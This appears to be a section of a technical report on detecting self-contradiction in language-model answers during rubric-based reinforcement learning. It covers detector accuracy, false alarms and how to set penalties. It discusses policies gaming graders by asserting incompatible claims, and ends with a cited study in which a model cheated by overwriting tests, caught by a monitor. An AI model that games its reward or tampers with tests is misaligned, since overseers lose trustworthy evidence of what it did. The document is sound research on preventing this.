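$$s = \frac{p_{\text{NLI}}\,\ell_{\text{NLI}} + p_{\text{LLM}}\,\ell_{\text{LLM}}}{p_{\text{NLI}} + p_{\text{LLM}}}$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the model calls the pair a contradiction and 0 if not, and p is the model's confidence. The system flags the pair if s is above 0.5. Because there are only two models, the more confident one decides the result when they disagree. If the classifier calls a pair a contradiction with 95% confidence and GPT-4o calls it consistent with 80% confidence, s is 0.54 and the system flags the pair.

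Mantravadi and colleagues compared this hybrid with each model alone on 100 sentence pairs, each from a single document. Their percentages imply that 38 pairs were real contradictions and 62 were not.

| Detector | Contradictions found (of 38) | False alarms (of 62) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 31 | 52 | 37.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 34 | 4 | 89.5% | 89.5% |

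The hybrid was better on both measures, with an overall accuracy of 92%, but its lead over GPT-4o in recall comes from five pairs. The test set contained only pairs that at least one of the three detectors had flagged, plus contradictions that the researchers had planted. It would leave out any natural contradiction that all three detectors missed, so real recall could be lower. Most of the 62 compatible pairs were ones that a detector had wrongly flagged, so the classifier's 52 false alarms are weak evidence of how often it would flag an ordinary pair.

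The hybrid's mistakes included some simple cases. It wrongly flagged a conflict between a rule that case summaries go to the opposing party automatically once submitted and a rule that two named people must approve the summaries before submission. Both can hold because they apply at different stages. It also missed a plain contradiction between a sentence requiring all joint projects after 10 April 2024 to follow a framework and another exempting them from it.

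Letting the more confident model decide is risky because confidence is a weak guide to accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that, across five kinds of error, GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its mistakes with at least 90% confidence. A simpler design would use the classifier only to choose which pairs to check and leave the verdict to the stronger model. Any contradiction the classifier discards is lost, so it should pass on every doubtful pair. If it keeps 90% of the contradictions and the stronger model catches 80% of those, the check finds 72% of the total.

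The *LegalWiz* filter would need changes before it could check ordinary answers. It drops bullet points and any sentence with fewer than ten words, so it would discard "Give the clot-dissolving drug now." Its similarity threshold could also remove conflicts between sentences that share few words, such as a diagnosis and a treatment that doesn't fit it.

Combining models helps only if they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues tried a cascade in which the best decision model passed its least confident cases to weaker ones. This improved accuracy on factual errors, but on contradictions the best version passed no cases on, so it did no better than the Perplexity model alone. A majority vote among three decision models did worse than the Perplexity model. The errors overlapped too much. Of the contradiction cases that at least one of the Perplexity model and GPT-6 Sol got wrong, about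 half were cases that both got wrong. The cascades did not include GPT-6 Sol, so the experiment did not test whether passing doubtful cases to a stronger model would help.

### Marking rubric items that exclude each other

Some conflicts are visible in the rubric before the policy writes anything. If one item looks for an ischaemic stroke and another for a haemorrhagic one, no answer about a single stroke should get credit for both. The grader can use this without a separate search:

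1. After the rubric is complete, a language model compares its items and records the pairs whose claims cannot both be true.
2. During training, the judge marks each item as usual.
3. A program flags the answer if the judge marks both items of any recorded pair as met.

With E as the set of recorded pairs and g_k as the judge's mark for item k, the flag is

$$f = \max_{(j,k)\in E} g_j\,g_k$$

which is 1 if the answer gets credit for an exclusive pair and 0 otherwise. Once the rubric is ready, the check needs no further model calls.

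The stroke rubric has only one item about the cause, so the check would not work on it as written. The developer could add "states that the stroke is haemorrhagic" with a weight of zero. The judge would mark the item, but it would affect the reward only through the flag. As with negative items, somebody has to think of the rival claim in advance. The check is therefore most useful for well-known alternatives, such as the two kinds of stroke, and for rubrics that already give points for incompatible claims, where no consistent answer can earn full marks. A developer could create such a rubric by merging points from several good answers, if one recommends surgery and another advises against it.

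A prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) is a useful starting point for finding the pairs. It tells a model to check whether a new item is the opposite of an existing one, for example because one requires what the other forbids. Differences in emphasis don't count, and neither do different limits, such as 120 and 150 words. But the two stroke items aren't opposites in this sense, since they look for different diagnoses. For a consistency check, the model should instead check whether one answer could truthfully make both claims about the same case.

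The prompt should also avoid the bare phrase "mutually exclusive", which has another meaning in rubric writing. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, the phrase means that no criterion repeats another, so that a model doesn't lose points twice for one mistake. A rubric can meet that standard and still contain two items that cannot both be true.

Each item in a recorded pair should require the answer to assert the claim, not just mention it. An answer that rules out a haemorrhagic stroke would meet an item worded "mentions haemorrhagic stroke", and the program would then wrongly flag the answer as contradictory.

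### When other items change the verdict

This check relies on the judge's marks, which can depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The judges assessed each rule once in its own call and once together with all the others. The rate of violations they found differed by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. In almost every case where the rate differed, the judge was more lenient when it saw the full list.

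In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

The judges' overall verdicts also disagreed with their separate ones more often as the list grew, in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with 57. Part of this increase may come from the larger number of separate verdicts, since one mistaken violation among them is enough to create a disagreement. If each verdict had a 1% chance of such a mistake, a set of 57 would contain at least one 44% of the time. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence of leniency.

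These results suggest giving the consistency check its own call, because a judge may be less likely to notice a contradiction when "does not contradict itself" is one of thirty rubric items. However, Liao and colleagues studied rules of behaviour rather than rubric items. They also measured whether verdicts changed, not which were right, so the stricter verdict could sometimes be wrong.

The effect on exclusive items is harder to predict. A judge given both stroke items in one call might credit only one because they conflict, and the program would then miss the contradiction. Telling the judge to mark every item independently could help, but Liao and colleagues had mixed results with prompting. Requiring a written verdict on every rule made three judges more consistent and two less so.

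Training the judge and rewriting the rules both worked better. The researchers trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to make its overall verdict match its separate ones, and the share of conversations with a disagreement fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. In another experiment, they left the judge unchanged and had an automated system revise the rules, mainly by adding exemptions and stating which rules take priority. The two best revisions removed the disagreement in 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations and created a new one in 4.0%. For exclusive items, the equivalent would be a rubric line on what the judge should do when an answer asserts both claims.

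### Why a flag should come with quotes

If a checker returns only the verdict "contradictory", a person who wants to confirm it has to search the whole answer for the conflict. In *LegalWiz*, human reviewers of the synthetic documents detected the planted contradictions in only 43% of cases. When annotators saw pairs of sentences from the same document, they agreed on 96% of them. That figure measures agreement, not accuracy, but judging two quoted sentences is much easier than finding them.

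Quotes also show whether the detector had a good reason for a correct flag or just guessed. When Llama 2 correctly called a CONTRADOC document contradictory, it quoted the altered sentence only 14.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4. Even this test was lenient, because one matching sentence was enough and the other quote could be irrelevant.

A program can confirm that each quoted sentence appears in the answer, ignoring differences in spacing. Another 2026 survey titled *SoK*, about grading legal exam answers, recommends treating a failed quote check as a system error and never as a reason to deduct points. So if the judge in a consistency check invents a quote, the grader should discard the flag or run the judge again, rather than reduce the policy's reward.

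The quote check confirms only that both sentences are in the document, not that they conflict. It would have passed the false alarm about the legal summaries, where both quotes were accurate. A second judge or a person still has to read the pair in context, at least for a sample of flags. Stored quotes make that review practical and can reveal repeated mistakes. For instance, if many flags pair a sentence about adults with one about children, the developer knows the judge is ignoring age groups and can correct its instructions before the next training run.

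## False alarms on nuanced answers

Careful answers often contain statements that would contradict each other without their qualifiers, such as doses for two age groups or a rule followed by its exception. A judge that overlooks the qualifier flags a consistent answer, and the policy loses reward for writing it. Such mistakes are common. In one set of tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, flagged between 14% and 40% of clean documents as contradictory, depending on the method. Few answers contradict themselves, so most flags from a judge with that error rate would be wrong.

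### False alarms on clean documents

The GPT-4o figures come from Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. They ran GPT-4o and a weaker open model, LLaMA3.2-90B, on the CONTRADOC documents. Their main interest was whether the models quote the right sentences, but they also report how often each model flagged a document under several methods:

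- The direct prompt asks whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, which sentences conflict.
- Majority voting runs the direct prompt several times and takes the most common verdict.
- Self-review shows the model the document and its first answer again. The model should keep the answer if it is very confident and update it otherwise.
- Sentence review starts with repeated searches of the document, each time without the sentences that the model has already quoted. The model then reads the collected sentences on their own and drops the flag if none seem inconsistent.

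| Method | GPT-4o: contradictory documents flagged | GPT-4o: clean documents flagged | LLaMA3.2-90B: contradictory documents flagged | LLaMA3.2-90B: clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 76.3% | 39.9% | 61.6% | 25.4% |
| Majority voting | 78.7% | 29.7% | 61.2% | 33.9% |
| Self-review | 67.0% | 14.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |
| Sentence review | 71.2% | 35.6% | 58.3% | 23.5% |

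Self-review removed 64% of GPT-4o's false alarms but only 12% of its correct flags. For LLaMA3.2-90B, it removed 53% of the false alarms and 57% of the correct flags, which is slightly worse than dropping flags at random. Majority voting cut GPT-4o's false alarms by a quarter but raised LLaMA3.2-90B's by a third. A method that helps one judge may not help another.

Sentence review helped neither model much. When GPT-4o reversed a verdict this way, the original verdict had been correct 53% of the time. The sentences alone probably lacked the context needed to tell a real conflict from an apparent one, which is another reason to show a second judge the whole answer.

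A false alarm can look as well supported as a correct flag. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o quoted an average of 2.2 sentences when it wrongly flagged a clean document and 2.1 when it correctly flagged a contradictory one. It did not quote the altered sentence in 30% of its correct flags, and it both flagged the document and quoted that sentence in only 54% of the contradictory documents.

Newer models are not always more cautious about flagging contradictions. GPT-4, given a similar prompt in the original CONTRADOC experiments, flagged far fewer clean documents than GPT-6 Sol, though it also found only about half as many contradictions. GPT-6 Sol's results on these documents, given earlier, are almost the same as those of GPT-4o with self-review. GPT-6 Sol gave a single verdict without reviewing it, so self-review might improve its results too.

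A developer who compares graders on a single accuracy score can miss these differences. Liu and colleagues give an example from a related task, checking answers against a source text. GPT-6 Sol and the Perplexity model had almost identical balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty answers caught and the share of clean answers passed. But GPT-6 Sol flagged 29% of the clean answers and missed 6% of the faulty ones, while the Perplexity model flagged 3% and missed 32%.

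### Tests on answers written by models

The news articles, stories and encyclopedia entries in CONTRADOC seldom give opposite advice for different cases, as medical and legal answers often do. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on such answers could be higher than 40%. It could also be lower, because Tan and colleagues' prompt did not define a contradiction or list any exemptions, and better instructions might prevent some mistakes.

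Wang and colleagues come closest to testing a careful prompt on real answers. Their prompt requires the judge to quote two incompatible passages and not to flag corrections, hedges, or statements about different conditions, times or viewpoints. The judge's precision was still only 53.7%, as mentioned earlier. Its F1 score of 62.5% was the highest of nine combinations of judge and input, and the lowest was 56.1%.

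Those figures imply that the judge found about 75% of the contradictions. The false positive rate can't be calculated from them alone, because it also depends on how many of the 2,500 answers contradict themselves. If 10% do, the judge wrongly flagged about 7% of the consistent answers. If 20% do, it wrongly flagged about 16%. The set was deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary text answers may be lower.

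Judges do better when they know what to compare. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash compared claims with documents and was more than 90% accurate both when they conflicted and when they didn't. The researchers also examined 50 of its apparent errors, about a third of the total, and found that a substantial portion came from faulty labels in the test data. Some of the false alarms in other studies may also be labeling mistakes.

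No published test seems to measure false alarms separately for conditional advice, exceptions and other qualified statements. Developers need this measurement more than any other, and it is fairly easy to make.

### Six kinds of answer at risk

For each kind, the table pairs a consistent example with a similar one that contradicts itself. A good judge should pass the first and flag the second.

| Kind | Consistent | Contradictory twin |
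|---|---|---|
| Conditional advice | If the tablets upset your stomach, take them with food. Otherwise, take them on an empty stomach. | Always take the tablets with food. Always take them on an empty stomach. |
| Competing views | Some historians say that drought destroyed the city. Others say that the drought came after its fall. | Drought destroyed the city. The drought came after its fall. |
| Change over time | Until the reform, landlords could evict tenants without a reason. Now they need one. | Landlords can now evict tenants without a reason. They now need a reason. |
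| Rule with an exception | Tenants must give two months' notice. If the home is unsafe, they can leave at once. | All tenants, without exception, must give two months' notice. If the home is unsafe, they can leave at once. |
| Self-correction | The total is £840. That leaves out the deposit, so the correct total is £960. | The total, including the deposit, is £840. You will pay £960 in total, including the deposit. |
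| Ranked possibilities | The rash is probably eczema. Psoriasis is possible but less likely. | The rash is eczema, not psoriasis. The rash is psoriasis, not eczema. |

Conditional advice is hardest to judge when the conditions overlap. "If you have a fever, postpone the vaccination" and "if you are over 65, get vaccinated now" both apply to a 70-year-old with a fever. Most readers would treat the fever as a reason to wait and see no contradiction, but a judge that checks each pair of statements for a possible conflict will find one. The judge should be instructed to identify which condition takes priority when the answer makes this clear, and not to flag the pair merely because the priority is unclear.

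Exceptions cause false alarms because writers rarely mention them when stating the general rule. Taken literally, "tenants must give two months' notice" covers tenants in unsafe homes too. Ordinary readers treat such a sentence as a default that a more specific sentence can override. The judge can do the same unless the answer rules out exceptions with words such as "always" or "in every case".

A judge can misread an answer that presents competing views, because one attribution may cover several sentences. An answer might include "Critics disagree. The drought came too late. The wells were still full." The last two sentences report the critics' view, though neither mentions the critics. A judge that reads each sentence alone will treat both as the answer's own claims.

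Scientific findings that change over time can mislead a judge in the same way. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ContraCrow, a system that takes claims from biology papers and searches other papers for contradictions. It flagged a 1985 claim that a protein occurs only in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell, because later research had found the protein elsewhere. The papers do conflict, but an answer that describes how the evidence changed would not contradict itself.

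A visible correction may be a fault without being a contradiction. In their prompt, Wang and colleagues classify "no, let me look again" as leaked reasoning, a separate category with its own penalty, and instruct the judge not to count the same passage again as a contradiction. A rubric can similarly use one item to penalize untidy writing and reserve the consistency check for conflicting claims that are never withdrawn.

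The same prompt treats "possibly", "more likely" and "cannot rule out" as signs that an answer is offering ranked alternatives. Its example is an answer that dates an artefact as "possibly late Shang" but does not exclude the early years of the next Chinese dynasty. If the extractor drops these words, as described earlier, the check will wrongly flag such answers as contradictory.

### Where people disagree

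People disagree about some apparent false alarms. Gokul and colleagues had two expert annotators read 140 examples, all with a planted contradiction, and the two agreed on 74% of them. They saw a conflict in only 17 of the 40 examples that needed three documents to produce one. They also missed 16 of the 100 simpler contradictions, and the researchers found on re-reading that all 16 were real. Because experts miss some plain contradictions, a set of answers that people have labelled "clean" will contain a few, and a judge that flags them will appear to be raising false alarms.

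Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from SNLI and its successor MNLI. They chose pairs where only three of the five original annotators had agreed. With 100 labels, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, because the researchers removed workers who did badly on easy pairs, and the rest got about 92% of those right. The classifiers of the time were almost perfect on pairs where people agreed but barely better than chance where they did not.

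Much of this disagreement is over the distinction between "neutral" and "contradiction", which a consistency check has to make. Chen and colleagues studied 1,000 of these pairs and found that people split between those two labels more often than between others, partly because they were unsure whether the two sentences referred to the same thing.

Ambiguous wording also causes disagreement, and rewriting the sentences can remove most of it. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed nine people the sentences "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Four called them a contradiction and five called them neutral. All nine chose contradiction when the first sentence was changed to "John and Anna are married to each other", and none did when it said that both of them were married. Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement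 (measured by kappa) rose from 0.12 to 0.67 once each sentence had only one reading.

Expert knowledge does not remove the problem either. Skarlinski and colleagues asked specialists to check 100 of ContraCrow's flags, and the specialists confirmed 70% of them. ContraCrow scores each claim from 0 to 10, but the specialists confirmed claims scored 9 or 10 no more often than claims scored 8. In a separate test, specialists looked for contradictions without seeing ContraCrow's reasoning. They agreed with each other on 75.5% of the claims and with ContraCrow on 60.4%.

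The 70% figure may be too high. On a benchmark of true and false statements, ContraCrow wrongly flagged 7% of the true ones. It flagged 6.85% of all claims in real papers, so if its error rate was the same, false alarms could account for nearly all of those flags. Perhaps the system made fewer mistakes on real papers, or perhaps the specialists accepted weak cases because its explanations were persuasive. The researchers were worried about the second possibility, so they ran the test without the explanations.

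The measured rate also depends on how self-contradiction is defined. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations with planted faults, counts a model as contradicting itself if it first calls something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". Under the decision rule given earlier, this is not a contradiction, because a primary factor can be one of several. A judge tuned on such examples would do well on that benchmark but raise false alarms on answers that add detail as they go.

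### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many answers contradict themselves. If that share is π, the true positive rate is t and the false positive rate is f, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are contradictory, roughly the rate at which Wang and colleagues' judge flagged answers from Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off. GPT-4o with the direct prompt would correctly flag 38 of the 50 and wrongly flag 379 of the other 950, so only 9% of its 417 flags would be correct. With self-review, it would correctly flag 34 answers and wrongly flag 137, so 20% of its flags would be correct.

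The next table repeats the calculation for other judges and other shares of contradictory answers. It uses the error rates measured on CONTRADOC, on the assumption that they stay the same on other text.

| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flags correct if 1% of answers are contradictory | If 5% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 76% | 40% | 2% | 9% | 32% |
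| GPT-4o, majority voting | 79% | 30% | 3% | 12% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, self-review | 67% | 14% | 4% | 20% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69% | 13% | 5% | 22% | 57% |
| Perplexity Decider | 55% | 5% | 10% | 37% | 73% |
| Clef | 27% | 1% | 21% | 59% | 87% |

Clef misses nearly three-quarters of the contradictions, but its flags are the most reliable. Its figures are also the least certain, because its false positive rate rounds to 1% and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. If 5% of answers contradict themselves, the proportion of its flags that are correct could be between 49% and 74%.

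The same judge's flags are more likely to be correct when more answers contradict themselves. At the start of training, few answers do, so most flags are wrong. If the policy learns to name two diagnoses and a fifth of its answers become contradictory, more than half of the flags from GPT-6 Sol would be correct.

A high precision figure in a paper can be misleading if contradictions are more common in the test set than in the answers being graded. In Gokul and colleagues' tests, 95% of the flags from Claude 3 Sonnet were correct when it reasoned before answering, and 62.5% of the test examples contained a contradiction. Their figures imply that the model found 57% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean examples. At those rates, if only 5% of answers were contradictory, 38% of its flags would be correct.

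Comparing claims in pairs makes false alarms much more likely. In the earlier example, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs had an 85% chance of flagging a clean answer with 20 claims. With 30 claims there are 435 pairs, and the chance rises to nearly 99%. To keep it at 5%, the classifier could make only about one mistake in 8,500 pairs. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors are not. A classifier that misunderstands one qualifier will probably make several related mistakes in the same answer and none in a simpler one. That lowers the share of clean answers with a false flag but concentrates the flags on answers with many qualifiers. The average number of false flags stays at about four per 30-claim answer.

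### Measuring the rate on one's own answers

Published false-alarm rates are a poor substitute for a test on the policy's own answers, because the rate depends on the prompts, the topics and the judge's instructions. The following procedure takes people who know the subject a few days.

1. Sample several thousand answers from the policy on the prompts it will see in training, and run the consistency check on all of them.
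2. Draw one random sample from the flagged answers and another from the unflagged ones. Mix them together and hide the judge's verdicts and quotes.
3. Have two people label each answer independently as contradictory, consistent or unclear, using the same written definition as the judge. For each contradiction, they should mark the conflicting passages and say how they read any ambiguous wording.
4. Have a third person settle the disagreements. Report how often the first two agreed, because a judge can't be expected to match the labels much more closely than people match each other.
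5. Calculate the error rates, giving each sample the weight of the group it came from.

The last step matters because flagged answers are usually a small part of the total but a large part of what people label. If the judge flagged F answers and passed U, and people find real contradictions in a share p of the flagged sample and a share m of the unflagged one, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{F(1-p)}{F(1-p)+U(1-m)} \qquad \text{TPR} = \frac{Fp}{Fp+Um}$$

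where FPR is the false positive rate and TPR the true positive rate. Suppose the judge flags 600 of 5,000 answers. People confirm 25% of the flagged sample and find contradictions in 4 of 400 unflagged answers. That gives an estimated 150 correct flags, 450 false alarms, 44 missed contradictions and 4,356 clean answers that the judge rightly passed. The false positive rate is 9.4% and the true positive rate is 77%.

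The false positive rate in this example is fairly reliable, but the true positive rate isn't, because it depends on just four missed contradictions. The share of unflagged answers that contain a contradiction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 57% to 93%. Labelling more unflagged answers would narrow that range, but slowly, because nearly all of them have no contradiction.

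Pairs of nearly identical answers, like those in the table above, are an easier way to find out what the judge misses. A developer can take consistent answers from the policy, sort them by kind, and edit a copy of each to remove the qualifier or add a conflicting claim. If the judge flags both versions, it is ignoring the qualifier, and if it passes both, it is probably too lenient. Fifty pairs of each kind will reveal a serious weakness but cannot show that the judge is safe. Even if it flags none of the 50 consistent versions, its false positive rate on that kind could be about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 consistent answers with no false positives.

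Wang and colleagues' set of 2,500 answers is a good example to follow for comparing judges, but not for estimating how often a judge will raise false alarms in training. They included the disputed answers described earlier and also favoured answers that the judges thought were faulty. This gives more difficult cases for the same labelling effort. But without weights to undo the selection, the error rates apply to a harder set of answers than the policy will produce.

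Labeling errors matter more as the judge improves. Suppose people overlook 15 of the 50 contradictory answers in a set of 1,000, and the judge flags 10 of those 15. Those 10 correct flags count as false alarms and add about 1 percentage point to the measured false-alarm rate. That is trivial for a judge with a rate of 40%, but it could double the rate of one as cautious as Clef. Once the first results are in, someone should re-read the apparent false alarms alongside the judge's quotes and correct any labels that were plainly wrong.

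The test also needs repeating during training, because answers may become longer and change in style. A judge that handled the original policy's answers well may not handle the new ones.

### What each remedy costs

The first thing to try is a clearer prompt that lists the six kinds of consistent answer, with an example of each and the twin that the judge should flag. Wang and colleagues' results show that exemptions alone do not solve the problem, but they did not run the same judge without exemptions, so how much the exemptions help is unknown. The risk of adding an exemption depends on how easily a policy can imitate an exempt answer. If the judge passes every sentence that begins with "in some cases", the policy can put its second diagnosis in such a sentence. Running the judge on the twins with and without each exemption would show how many real conflicts that exemption lets through.

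Self-review is worth trying with a strong judge, although it made GPT-4o drop about one in eight of the contradictions it had found. The results with LLaMA3.2-90B are a reason to test self-review before using it with a weak judge. With majority voting, GPT-4o kept all its detections, but its false positive rate was still 30%.

Requiring two different judges to agree can remove far more false alarms. If GPT-6 Sol and the Perplexity model made independent mistakes, both would flag only 0.65% of clean documents and 38% of contradictory ones. With 5% of answers contradictory, about 75% of the joint flags would be correct. But their errors overlap, and in the worst case GPT-6 Sol would flag everything the Perplexity model flags. Requiring agreement would then remove no false alarms, and only 37% of the joint flags would be correct. The real figure lies between 37% and 75%, and a developer can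 measure it by running both judges on the same labelled answers.

Raising the confidence needed for a flag helps only if the judge is more confident when it is right. ContraCrow's highest scores were no more reliable than its lowest passing score. The labelled sample will show whether a given judge does better.

The judge can use a third verdict for doubtful cases. *Semantic Commit* (2025), a study of how people update the stored instructions of AI systems, separates direct conflicts from ambiguous ones. In a direct conflict, the statements cannot both be true on a normal reading of the same context, while an ambiguous conflict disappears once the reader has more background. A grader could withhold credit only for direct conflicts and record the ambiguous ones for people to review. Like any rule against flagging doubtful cases, this may let vaguely worded contradictions go unpenalized.

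If the check compares pairs of claims, the most effective way to reduce false alarms is to compare fewer pairs. Suppose the 30 claims cover six subjects, with five claims about each. Comparing only claims about the same subject leaves 60 pairs instead of 435, and with a 1% error rate per pair, the chance of a false flag falls from 99% to 45%. That is still too high for a reward, so a stronger judge would have to confirm each flag. The check would also miss conflicts between subjects, such as a treatment that doesn't fit the diagnosis.

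## Turning a flag into lost credit

After the judge flags an answer, the grader has to decide how much reward to take away. Taking too little leaves the policy better off contradicting itself, while taking too much heavily penalizes consistent answers that the judge flags by mistake. For most rubrics, it is best to start by canceling only the credit that depends on the conflicting claims. A deduction can also work, but with the detectors tested so far it has to be about two to four times what the policy gains by contradicting itself.

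### Five rules and one stroke answer

The grader can respond to a flag in five ways:

- void the items that rest on the conflicting claims and keep the rest of the score
- add an item such as "contradicts itself" to the rubric, with a negative weight
- multiply the whole reward by a discount such as 0.5 (MOCC-R1, a training method covered later, uses a multiplier)
- set the whole reward to zero
- drop the rollout from the batch, so that it has no influence on the update

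The stroke rubric shows how these differ. An answer with the right diagnosis earns 0.83, as does one that asserts both diagnoses, while a wrong diagnosis earns 0.42. Suppose the policy picks the right diagnosis 60% of the time and the judge is GPT-4o with self-review, which flagged 67% of contradictory documents and 14.4% of clean ones in the tests described earlier.

| Rule | Reward after a flag (0.83 without the check) | Average for committing to one diagnosis | Average for asserting both |
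|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No flags | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Void the diagnosis item | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Add a negative item of weight 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Halve the reward | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Set the reward to zero | 0 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Drop the rollout | None | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The averages in the last row cover only the rollouts that stay in the batch. The voiding row assumes the worst case for honest answers, in which every false alarm is about the diagnosis.

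Voiding, halving and zeroing all make it better to commit to one position here, but the negative item does not. Dropping leaves the contradictory answers that remain with their full advantage.

The rules also differ greatly in how much credit an honest answer loses when the judge flags it by mistake. Under voiding, a right answer falls to 0.42 if the false alarm concerns the diagnosis, but loses nothing if the alarm concerns two doses that no item mentions. Halving cuts the whole score whatever the flag concerns, so better answers lose more. A perfect answer loses 0.5, and one worth 0.2 loses 0.1. With the negative item, the right answer loses 0.14 and still scores higher than a wrong one. Dropping the flagged answer wastes a sample but does not penalize the answer.

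Zeroing is the harshest because it scores a flagged right answer below a wrong one. Take a GRPO group with two right answers, one of which the judge wrongly flags, and two wrong answers. Under zeroing, the unflagged right answer gets an advantage of +1.41, the flagged one gets −1.41, and the wrong ones get 0. The two right answers cancel out, so the group gives the policy no net signal about which diagnosis is right. Under voiding, the unflagged right answer gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, which still favours the right diagnosis overall.

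Before voiding credit, the grader has to identify which items depend on the conflicting claims. It can delete every sentence that makes either claim and mark the items again. Any item that loses its credit depended on those sentences. The grader should void the items on both sides of the conflict. If it cancelled only the wrong claim, the policy would still get credit for the right one, and so would still be rewarded for stating both.

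Several recent reward designs already use the stricter rules for other faults. *CARE* (2026) sets the rubric score to zero if an answer violates any of its constraints against reward hacking. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, cancels the credit for the final answer and all positive items when a judge confirms a listed mistake. Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential item, only partly meets two, mixes languages, or gets stuck repeating itself. A consistency flag would fit into any of these designs, but a judge can spot mixed languages much more reliably than a contradiction, and zeroing credit makes sense only when false alarms are rare.

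### Why a small penalty can be outvoted

A negative item needs no change to the way the grader adds up scores, but the other items can outweigh it. Suppose a rubric has ten positive items and one negative item for self-contradiction, all of weight 1. In the reward formula from Mahmoud and colleagues, a consistent answer that meets five positive items scores 6/11, with five points for those items and one for not contradicting itself. If the answer can meet two more items by contradicting itself, it scores 7/11, even though the judge catches the contradiction.

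Some graders divide by the positive weights only, but that does not help, because the same two answers then earn 5/10 and 6/10. Even with a perfect judge, the negative item needs a weight above 2 for this contradiction to lower the score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric as a remedy for this weakness. A language model sorts the rubric's items into two to five groups and gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its items and the clause does not apply, so meeting the other items can't make up for the fault. A clause such as "names two incompatible causes" would be a broad form of voiding, because it would remove the whole group's credit.

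Failure clauses seem to work for other faults. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer did not lower its score under the ordinary reward, but lowered it by 1.4 points with grouping alone and by 5.8 points under ProRubric. After training, the ProRubric policy scored 36.8 on the physicians' held-out criteria, about 11 points more than the policy trained on the ordinary reward but still well below the untrained model. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can lose the points for one group and make them up in another.

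### How large a penalty has to be

Imperfect detection raises the size of the penalty needed. Let r be the average reward of a consistent answer, g the extra reward from contradiction, and λ the penalty that the grader subtracts after a flag. The judge flags a share t of contradictory answers and a share f of consistent ones, so the average rewards are

$$\text{consistent: } r-\lambda f \qquad\qquad \text{contradictory: } r+g-\lambda t$$

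Contradiction stops paying when the left side is larger, which gives

$$\lambda > \frac{g}{t-f}$$

At the smallest penalty that works, consistent answers lose an average of

$$\lambda f = \frac{g\,f}{t-f}$$

With self-review, GPT-4o flags 67% of contradictory answers and 14.4% of consistent ones, so the penalty must exceed 1.9g, and consistent answers lose an average of 0.27g. With the direct prompt, it flags 76.3% of contradictory answers and 39.9% of consistent ones. The penalty must then exceed 2.7g, and consistent answers lose an average of 1.1g, which is more than a contradiction gains.

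In the ten-item rubric, where an answer gains two items by contradicting itself, the negative item would need a weight above 3.8 with self-review and above 5.5 with the direct prompt. Giving it the same weight as the other items would be far too low.

The required penalty also depends on how often the policy is right. In the stroke example, asserting both diagnoses gains 0.17 on average when the policy is right 60% of the time, so with self-review the penalty has to exceed 0.32. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the gain is 0.33 and the penalty has to exceed 0.63. Using the same penalty for all prompts will therefore make it too small on the hardest ones, where hedging gains the most.

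The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The judge flags all consistent answers at the same rate, whatever they contain.
- It catches profitable contradictions as often as unprofitable ones.
- The grader can subtract the full penalty. If it cuts negative rewards off at zero, an answer can never lose more than it earned.
- The policy responds to average reward, and the judge's error rates stay the same during training.

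A coding experiment gives a rough check on the calculation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. Passing earned 3 points and working code format earned 0.5. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, cheating earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Honest attempts therefore earned more, but on these numbers the advantage disappears if the success rate falls to 20%. Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems reduced cheating, as the calculation predicts.

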